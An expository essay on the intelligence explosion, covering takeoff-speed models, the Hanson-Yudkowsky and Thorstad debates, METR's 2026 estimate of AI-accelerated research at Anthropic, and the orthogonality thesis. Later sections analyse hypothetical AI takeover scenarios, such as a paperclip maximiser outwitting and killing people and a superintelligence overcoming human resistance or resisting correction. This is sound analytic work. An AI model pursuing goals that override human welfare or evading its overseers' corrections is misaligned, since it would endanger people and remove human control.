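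While AI was improving itself, it would be hard to tell whether a singularity was coming. If its monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, a forecaster using dA/dt = kA^r would predict one. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite. A temporary slowdown would not rule out a singularity either, because faster growth later could make up for it. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether generations are getting shorter.

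Growth can also be dangerous even if its curve keeps the same shape. If AI made research a constant ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier rate.

### What A measures

These models do not specify what A represents. In the version based on Jones's equation, A is the efficiency of software that can already do research as well as a person. An explosion in A would then produce an enormous number of equally capable researchers, which Ord calls a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards this as something like a lower bound, because those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

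Measuring intelligence directly is harder, partly because researchers disagree about what it is and partly because the same progress can look different on different scales. In chess's Elo rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds. Both scales are valid, so a claim that AI is improving "exponentially" means little without a stated scale.

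Ord shows that singularities depend less on the choice of scale. If A goes to infinity at some date, the logarithm of A does too, so people using either scale would agree on the date. They might still disagree about whether growth before then was faster than exponential.

The choice of measure matters a great deal when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't. Suppose A is the average number of hours an AI works before making a mistake. When A is 100, the AI completes about 99% of one-hour tasks without a mistake, and when A is 1,000, about 99.9%. If A becomes infinite, the success rate reaches 100%. Nothing impossible has happened, because the singularity comes from the choice of measure.

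METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite horizon could perfectly do the kinds of task in METR's tests, however long they took. It might still be unable to keep learning on the job, and another AI might do far harder tasks with much less computing power. Unlimited efficiency could also leave an AI with limits. AI companies have made much of their recent progress by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord doubts that any amount of computing power would be enough where no such check exists.

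## Whether a fast takeoff is likely: objections, replies and measurements

The equations allow a fast takeoff, a slow one or none at all, depending on how strongly better AI speeds up the research that improves it. People argued about the strength of this effect for decades before anyone could measure it. Some of the earliest doubters of a fast takeoff were transhumanists who expected superhuman AI.

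### Doubts among transhumanists in 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea of the singularity from thirteen people, himself included, and Vinge replied to each. The commentators mostly objected to Vinge's claim that nobody could understand superhuman minds, whereas the audiences he was used to doubted that machines could ever match human ones. Hanson and Max More, the founder of Extropianism, also objected to how suddenly Vinge expected everything to change.

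Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, an email to the Extropians' list, pointed out that most thoughtful people would accept that AI might transform the world beyond recognition over the next billion years. Vinge thought this would probably take only a few years once superhuman AI existed. He argued by analogy with evolution, in which faster trials bring faster progress. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors that do the thinking get faster, and he thought history contradicted it. Progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years, although human brains ran no faster. In the twentieth century, computers became enormously faster without much effect on economic growth.

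He also doubted the scenario in which an engineer makes herself 1% smarter and then uses the extra intelligence to do it again more quickly. This works only if each 1% gain is as easy to find as the last. Schools teach the most valuable things first, so extra years of schooling eventually add less and less. Computers had made chip designers far more capable for decades, but Moore's law had not accelerated, because the chips had become harder to design.

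Hal Finney replied on the mailing list that computers still did too small a share of the world's thinking to matter much. Once they did most of it, he argued, the world's total brainpower would grow as fast as its computing power. Hanson thought this plausible, but estimated that brainpower would then double only every two years or so, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's singularity.

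More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he saw no reason for superintelligence to follow quickly and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not found a way to raise it. An AI that thought much faster than a person would still have to wait for its experiments to finish. It would also need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies before it could change much outside its computer.

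On timing, Vinge referred More back to his analogy and added that a slow takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed but was unwilling to defend them.

Vinge described how he might turn out to be wrong. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why machines had never matched people, and suggested they might blame "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, which he did not claim was true, the most that software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of computing power would add the same amount to that limit, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only steady progress in software.

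Vinge also said he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers kept trying to engineer large systems whose every step they could predict, but that a singularity was probably on its way if they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology. AI companies now train neural networks instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and nobody can fully predict what a large model will do. By Vinge's test this favours a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one would be sudden.

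### Could one project pull far ahead?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's arguments about takeoff speed, from blog posts in 2008 and a live debate in 2011. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Both expected machines to take over much of the world's thinking, but they disagreed about whether one small project could get far enough ahead of everyone else to control the world.

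Yudkowsky's central argument was that past growth curves are the wrong guide to an AI that could rewrite its own code, because such an AI would improve the designer as well as the designs. Previously, designs accumulated while the designer stayed much the same. Natural selection designed every animal, but the animals almost never changed how natural selection works (sexual reproduction was a rare exception). People then built up science and technology, in which each discovery makes others easier, but they did it with much the same brain as the first farmers.

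People often objected that each small gain in intelligence might take exponentially more work. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and each step towards human intelligence did not seem to have taken exponentially longer. In his "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, a small team finds some deep insights, adds them to published research and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

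Hanson's central argument was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which a large community of builders and users collects over time. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and led a team that did so. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could ever get far ahead of everyone else by improving the tools it used to improve its tools, this team seemed ideally placed to do it. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Yudkowsky thought that this feedback loop was too weak, because better tools left the brains that used them unchanged.

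Hanson expected fast change. He counted three great accelerations in history, which came with the first humans, farming and industry, and thought each had made growth a hundred or more times faster. After another like them, the world economy might double every month. But he expected many people to share in this growth, because first movers had gained less each time. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking over land and neighbours copying them. Edinburgh helped start the Industrial Revolution but never came close to ruling the world. Hanson attributed this trend mainly to information leaking more easily.

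Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against these accelerations. If changes to the designer matter most, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three accelerations seem to have been about equally large. Yudkowsky seemed to credit writing for the acceleration that came with farming. Hanson found this implausible because few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did not help them farm. Still, he gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance of being right and was glad that somebody was working on it.

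AI has so far developed more as Hanson predicted than as Yudkowsky did. In 2011 Yudkowsky observed that AI projects mostly wrote their own code and shared little, like separate species. But the leading models of 2026 come from several large companies that all build on the transformer, which Google's researchers published. However, Yudkowsky's prediction is mainly about what happens once an AI can do the research itself, so it has barely been tested. Hanson's prediction also depends on information continuing to leak.

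### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the general case step by step in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He wrote "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" stood for one that is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

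1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. He used "soon" to mean within decades and "before long" to mean within centuries, so his argument could succeed without any takeoff that Yudkowsky would call fast.

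The third premise depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build an AI 10% more intelligent than themselves, that AI builds one 10% more intelligent again, and so on. The 25th AI in the series is more than ten times as intelligent as people. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no AI in the series is more than about 21% more intelligent than people.

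Chalmers defended the thesis by pointing out that small differences in ability can have large results. Alan Turing's brain was not so different from an average one, but he helped to invent the computer, while most people design nothing important. This is good evidence that ability matters for a single invention, but much weaker evidence that each invention will lead to another just as large.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gave five reasons to doubt the growth premise. He first argued that the burden of proof lies with those who predict that growth will keep accelerating until machines are many times more intelligent than people. Such growth would be extraordinary, so they need very good evidence, and he thought they had not provided enough. They can reply that growth accelerated enormously with farming and industry, but those are only a few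 cases, and historians still argue about what caused them.

Thorstad then argued that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can accept this figure, because better AI software supplies more AI researchers, while better chips did not produce more human ones. Thorstad's evidence suggests that the difficulty is large, but it doesn't show whether the extra AI researchers would outweigh it.

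His third objection was that bottlenecks would limit the speedup. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole job gets only ten times faster. The best reply is that AI could also speed up the slow part, for example by replacing a large experiment with several small ones. This will work in some kinds of research and fail in others, so how much bottlenecks limit the speedup has to be measured.

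Thorstad's fourth reason was physical limits. Transistors cannot keep shrinking once they are only a few atoms wide, and power stations take years to build. These are strong objections to an explosion that depends on better hardware, but weaker ones if it depends on better software for existing computers. The human brain also runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows much more intelligence per watt than today's data centres provide.

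Finally, Thorstad argued that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting. This is close to Murphy's Counterpoint. But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale, as with chess ratings. A takeoff depends on how much each gain speeds up AI research, which neither chess ratings nor weather forecasts measure.

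### Does computing power limit AI research?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure one of these bottlenecks by asking whether AI companies can use more researchers to make up for scarce computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 28% more computing power per researcher, σ is about 2.6. An intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips is plausible if σ is above 1, but not if it is below.

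The data cover headcount, pay, the rental price of AI chips and the size of training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu analysed them twice, measuring computing power first as a raw amount and then as the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest models.

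| Data used | σ, counting raw computing power | σ, counting near-full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with computing priced differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run extra experiments.

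The two analyses disagree because computing became cheaper while the largest models became bigger. As the price of computing power fell, companies bought far more of it per researcher, which makes it look like a good substitute for people. But if researchers have to test their ideas on nearly full-size models, the cost of each test rose faster than their pay, and companies may have bought the extra computing power just to keep running those tests.

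Neither analysis is convincing. The analysis based on raw computing power has better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so reversed it. The raw-computing analysis also gave a σ below 1 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they priced computing, although they describe the results of their checks as similar.

The analysis based on experiments relies on a guess about how much computing power companies used for research. According to a news report, OpenAI used a third as much for research as for training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. They admit that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot.

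The answer probably depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. If AI gets much better at these predictions, it could ease the bottleneck even with a fixed supply of chips. The data can't show whether this is happening, because they stop in 2024, before AI did much of the research.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that a sudden catastrophe would require a chain of events to happen quickly. A superintelligent AI would have to possess or acquire the necessary knowledge, use it to gain control over the world, and then misuse that control. Learning anything new about the physical world requires experiments, which take time.

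In Luuk's model, intelligence is the chance that an AI picks the best idea to test instead of choosing at random. An AI that always picks the best idea can be at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time, because both have to wait equally long for each result. In simulations where each test took 100 times as long, even an AI that always picked the best idea needed about 95 times as long to finish.

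This result depends heavily on Luuk's assumptions that the AI cannot design a quicker test, run a thousand tests at once or replace a test with a calculation. Luuk also accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. The argument therefore supports More's position better than it supports the claim that superintelligence will be slow to arrive. A superintelligence might appear quickly and still need years to develop a new drug or a new kind of factory.

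### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

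Sixteen interviewees gave technical reasons to doubt that AI improving itself would lead to explosive growth. Eleven discussed computing power as a possible limit and five discussed data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two thought the difficulty was recognising good ideas, since an AI can easily produce many bad ones.

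Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher said that his colleagues had seen the arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. Others admitted that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and sceptics added that the companies need to impress investors. Academics face pressure too, and one said that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

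These numbers are not poll results, because only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and ten of those 25 were found through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. The interviews are more useful as a record of what people said would change their minds. One company researcher suggested watching for a time horizon of 40 hours, which might take another five doublings. Just over a year later, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks.

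### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Until recently, the main way to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research was to ask the researchers. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

METR's November assessment relied much less on opinion. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

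METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

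The uncertainty is larger than that interval suggests. Other analyses of the scores gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. When it included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than other companies do.

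The cause of the speed-up matters too, because a company can also go faster by buying more chips. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.7, which matches the AI Futures Project's figure.

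Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

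Anthropic had also been more definite in public than in private. In August it acknowledged a large speed-up from AI in its public risk report, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

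The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

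An intelligence explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing as the models improve, so a doubled pace alone is not one. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but only later measurements can show whether the speed-up keeps growing.

The redactions also bear on the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because Hanson expected leaks to keep rivals close together and Anthropic withheld evidence to avoid helping its rivals. Twelve of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues mentioned competitive advantage as a reason for companies to keep research-capable AI to themselves. If one company worked twice as fast as its rivals and they learned nothing from it, its lead would grow by a year's worth of their progress every year. However, METR's main comparison was between Anthropic and its own past, so it is not evidence of such a gap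 between companies.

### Which objections the evidence weakens

Sceptics had a stronger case a year earlier. El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025) that nobody had ever observed the process Good described. Experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off. Every major advance in the design of AI models had come from people. The newest model in his data was OpenAI's o3, and his evidence ended in the third quarter of 2025, just before the acceleration METR measured.

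Some of this evidence was weak even then. He calculated his chart of steady progress from the growth of training compute and a standard formula for how much a model improves with more compute, not from measured results, so it could not have revealed a speed-up caused by AI. He also found that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research and development rose almost fivefold. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

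El Louadi's stricter claim has held up better. He was looking for AI that could keep improving itself without people, whereas METR studied a company where people improve AI with AI's help. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI agent from its "improver", the process that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. An agent can keep getting better while its improver stays the same. Recursive self-improvement requires the improver to get better too, and higher scores for the agent do not prove that it has. At Anthropic the improver is a combination of people and AI, and METR's assessment is good evidence that it has become faster. It is still unknown whether the AI could do the job alone.

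The assessment also weakens Hanson's 1998 objection that much faster computers had not sped up progress, since AI now seems to be speeding it up in at least one field. It also supplies some of the evidence that Thorstad said was missing, but it doesn't refute his arguments that bottlenecks and harder-to-find ideas will slow growth. A company that suddenly gains many AI assistants will speed up for a while even if each new idea is harder to find than the last, so one fast year doesn't rule out a later slowdown. Thorstad will look right if Anthropic's models improve greatly by late 2027 but its speed-up is still about twofold. If the speed-up has reached four or five times without a matching increase in computing power, a bottleneck will be much harder to believe in.

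The 2026 evidence is the weakest reply to people who accept rapid progress in AI but doubt that the rest of the world will change as fast. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, without assuming that this will lead to superintelligence. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. In 1998, More made a similar point, noting that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity seemed to improve.

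Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate does not contradict them, because it applies only to well-specified tasks. Anthropic could double its pace again while hospitals and courts changed no faster. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is weakest for AI research itself, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for other institutions to adapt. A takeoff could therefore be well under way inside a few companies before it had much effect on anyone else.

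## Whether greater intelligence brings benevolence

A fast takeoff would be good for people only if the minds it produced treated them well. Yudkowsky at first assumed they would. From 1996, when he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, until about 2000, he wanted someone to build any kind of superintelligence as soon as possible, by whatever method worked. He saw no need to give it good goals, because he expected it to find better ones than people could.

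### The case for a super-ethical superintelligence

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, a 2008 essay about his own mistakes, Yudkowsky traces his former belief that greater intelligence brings benevolence to arguments with his parents. They told him that experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence, and he decided that people who played intelligence down did not understand it. When someone later objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were playing it down too. He had used his intelligence to work out his own code of ethics. He also reasoned that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. In that problem, two people each gain by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if they both do it than if neither does. He concluded that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality."

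*The Singularitarian Principles* develops the argument further under its principle of Intelligence. Yudkowsky called intelligence "the essence of morality", because morality is about decisions and decisions are made of thought. He argued that almost everyone in the past, including his younger self, had got moral questions wrong because they lacked arguments that somebody found later. He believed that at least as many deep arguments were still undiscovered, and gave this as his ultimate reason for being a Singularitarian. He added that people who argue against the authority of intelligence are relying on it themselves.

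This is a good argument that moral progress requires intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence is enough. Understanding the Prisoner's Dilemma takes more intelligence than a chimpanzee has, but a successful con artist understands it very well and still cheats people.

To get from intelligence to benevolence, the argument needs four premises:

1. There are facts about what is right, whatever anyone happens to want. Philosophers call this moral realism.
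2. More intelligent minds are better at discovering facts, including these.
3. A mind that discovers what is right will be motivated to do it. Philosophers call this moral internalism.
4. Doing what is right includes being kind to people.

If there are no moral facts, a superintelligence cannot discover any. It could still make its values more consistent, as people do when they argue about ethics, but it would be improving whatever values it started with. Even if there are moral facts, a superintelligence might know what is right and have no interest in doing it.

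Yudkowsky began to doubt the fourth premise while he still believed the others. In the *Principles* he said it was "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, but unknown whether this would mean kindness and love. If such machines broke people up for their atoms, he thought, perhaps the machines would be right, and people who understood the issues equally well would agree. He thought humanity could share the goal of a singularity certain to kill everyone, since dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. The argument for trusting superintelligence therefore gave people no assurance that they would survive it.

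In 1997 he had also tried to prove that building a superintelligence was right even though nobody knew what "right" meant. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs the proof from memory. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and V the value of an action if it does. If life has no meaning, every action is worth zero. The expected value of an action is then

p × V + (1 − p) × 0

One argument holds that if life has no meaning, it makes no difference what anyone does, so people should act as if it has one. Philosophy has failed to discover that meaning in 2,500 years, so people should build a superintelligence to find it for them. On this argument, anyone who worries that the machine would wipe out humanity is implying either that wiping out humanity is right, or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine is not wrong.

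Yudkowsky later found many flaws in this proof. If every action were worth 100 in a meaningless world, the second term would also cancel, so the proof has nothing to do with meaninglessness in particular. More seriously, he had imagined "should" as a force that acts on any mind that works out what it should do. This is the third premise, which he had not noticed he was assuming.

Yudkowsky's doubts began with the second term. In 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. If those preferences count, some actions are worse than others even in a meaningless world, so the term no longer cancels. He thought of his funder, Brian Atkins, who would presumably rather not die. He did not want to take Atkins's money under false pretences, so he started working on a "fallback morality", which programmers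 would give to an AI in case it could not derive any motives from pure logic.

### What *Creating Friendly AI* proposed

Yudkowsky developed the fallback into a near-book-length design for Friendly AI, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI being less intelligent than people or believing something false, because it would fail once the AI improved. He also assumed that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so it would have to want to be Friendly.

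The main parts of the proposal were:

- Programmers should not expect an AI to have human motives. Selfishness and the urge to retaliate evolved in people for reasons that don't apply to an AI, so it would have neither unless somebody built them in.
- Friendliness should be the AI's only ultimate goal. It would value everything else, including its own survival and self-improvement, only as a means to that goal.
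- The AI should be uncertain what Friendliness is. It would treat its current definition as an estimate and the programmers' corrections as evidence, so it would have no reason to resist them.
- The AI should be able to examine how it came to have its goals. If it found that one of them resulted from a programmer's typing error or prejudice, it would treat that goal as a mistake.
- Programmers should install backup safeguards early, including checks for mistakes, rules against certain actions and a hardware "flight recorder", in case the AI took off before they expected it to.

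Yudkowsky used a made-up political dispute to show why the AI should not simply adopt its programmers' opinions. The Dexters want everyone to drive on the right, and the Sinisters want everyone to drive on the left. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and use that. Many real disputes are harder because people would still disagree even if they knew all the facts. Yudkowsky hoped that an ideal Friendly AI would improve on its makers' philosophy as well as their factual knowledge, and do the right thing "even if all programmers get the Friendly action wrong".

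The design keeps the second premise, since it relies on a better mind to understand ethics better. It replaces the third with a goal that programmers build in. Understanding what people mean by "friendly" would help the AI only because it already had the goal of being friendly. The goal system is therefore critical, and the programmers would have to get it right before the AI became too powerful for them to correct.

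Yudkowsky now admitted that AI could be dangerous, but he did not reconsider the plans he had made when he believed it could not be dangerous. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". He gave up the open-source project but still wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. He also still opposed regulation in *Creating Friendly AI*. He later thought that losing confidence gradually had made it too easy to keep the same strategy and find new reasons for it.

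### Intelligence without good goals

He gave up the third premise some time after 2002, while planning a science-fiction story in which a physical effect forced a particular outcome without any mind behind it. *My Naturalistic Awakening* recounts how he compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three steer the future into a small range of outcomes. An AI could do the same with a model that predicts the results of its actions and a function that scores them. The scores need not reflect what is right. He realized that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing, by turning everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

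Nick Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general idea that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. His best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

Suppose an AI scores plans only by the number of paperclips they produce, and it is choosing between three. It could run one factory well and make a billion paperclips. It could take over the world's steel industry, which produces nearly two billion tonnes a year, and make about 2 × 10^15 one-gram paperclips annually. Or it could extract all the iron in the Earth, which would make about 2 × 10^27 paperclips and kill everyone. It correctly predicts the deaths, but they don't affect the score, so it chooses the third plan. A less intelligent AI might never have found a way to carry out that plan, and would have run the factory instead.

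If an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, more intelligence would help it predict how people will try to stop it. It might also be able to write an excellent essay on why killing them is wrong. It could change its own goal, but it would judge that change by how many paperclips would result, and it would make fewer if it cared about people. If programmers had given the same AI a different scoring function, it could have used the same abilities to cure diseases.

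Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant can reply that an AI that pursues paperclips at any cost is not fully rational. On their view, reason can judge goals as well as find ways of achieving them, and this AI has made a mistake about its goal. Chalmers noted in his 2010 paper that this view gives more hope of a moral superintelligence than David Hume's, on which reason alone cannot tell anyone what to want. But the AI is no less dangerous for being irrational in this sense, because it can still design machines and outwit people. To reassure us, Kantians would have to show that no mind could become so good at science and strategy without also learning to judge its own goals. That might be true, but it is a claim about how minds develop, and the meaning of "rational" can't establish it.

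One reply is that people often become kinder as they learn more. Someone who reads about slavery may come to oppose it, so knowledge seems to affect what people want. But human readers usually already have some sympathy for people who suffer, which a moral argument can appeal to. An AI without anything like that sympathy might understand the argument and remain unmoved. Today's models learn from human writing, so they may pick up something like human sympathy along with the arguments. That would be a reason for hope about AI built this way, though not about superintelligence in general.

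When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan about the thesis, Caplan accepted that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to be sure whether he agreed. The claim that AIs are not automatically nice is enough to refute the early Singularitarian assumption, but it does not show that an AI will be hostile. The thesis concerns only which minds are possible, and how likely each one is depends on how people build AI.

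The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought people could make an AI benevolent by training it to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and to value that happiness. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the universe with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard answered that an AI better than people at recognising happiness would not make such an obvious mistake.

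Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that no practical set of examples can pick out a single concept. In his example, an AI gets three pictures of smiles, labelled positive, and eight of frowns, cats and other things, labelled negative. "Happy human face" fits all eleven labels, and so does "anything shaped like a smile". Even at 10 by 10 pixels, there are 2^100 possible black-and-white pictures. A concept can include or exclude each one, so there are 2^(2^100) possible concepts. Each labelled picture rules out half of the remaining concepts, so eleven labels still leave an enormous number.

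Hibbard has a point, because learning systems learn some concepts more readily than others and often generalise much as people do. But he was defending the AI's ability to recognise happiness, while Yudkowsky was worried about what it would value. An AI could easily tell a molecular smiley face from a happy person and still value both, if its training had never required it to choose between them.

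Yudkowsky held that moral claims can be true. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* he discusses an AI instructed to "Do what I want", which could satisfy the instruction by changing what its owner wants. He therefore argued that "right" refers to a fixed set of standards, which would stay the same even if someone altered people's desires. On this view, a superintelligence could discover which moral claims are true, but it would act on them only if it already cared about those standards.

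### From Friendly AI to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky next gave up the assumption that he should act on his best idea at the time. He had excused this on the grounds that people were dying and someone might develop nanotechnology weapons first. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes his realising that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready," because a superintelligence built on a partial understanding would kill people however good the excuse for hurrying. He also revised what the AI should aim at. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that it act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree.

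Shane Legg, later of DeepMind, objected in the comments on the 2008 essay. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness was not a separate part to add to a finished AI: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." If both were right, people who had not solved Friendliness would build the first powerful AI.

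By 2025 he had also given up hope that anyone would solve it in time. The New Statesman wrote that he had "dramatically changed his mind" since the early 2000s. That year he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues roughly as follows:

1. AI companies don't write a model's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the model behaves well in training, and nobody understands the result well enough to read its goals from the numbers.
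2. Many different sets of drives would produce good behaviour in training, and most of them are not what the company wanted.
3. A superintelligence would satisfy its drives in ways that were not available to it during training, and few of those ways would leave room for people.
4. It would be capable enough to succeed against any human resistance.
5. The first failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it and try again.

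They conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like current methods. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that AIs already show signs of "weird alien drives", and that much smarter ones would rearrange the world for their own purposes until "we die as a side effect". Like the paperclip AI, they could do this without hating anyone.

The argument depends mostly on its second and third steps. Yudkowsky supports them by comparing training with natural selection, which shaped people to leave as many descendants as possible. People now understand this and use contraception anyway. The analogy is a good reply to anyone who expects an AI to adopt its makers' goals as soon as it understands them. But AI companies, unlike natural selection, can question their products and correct them before they spread. This helps only if the companies can detect a bad drive while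 the AI is still weak enough to correct.

An AI with imperfect drives might also still care enough about people to spare them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction with near certainty, which requires almost every error in an AI's drives to be fatal. That is a much stronger claim than the orthogonality thesis. The fourth step also depends on how far one AI could get ahead of everyone else, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

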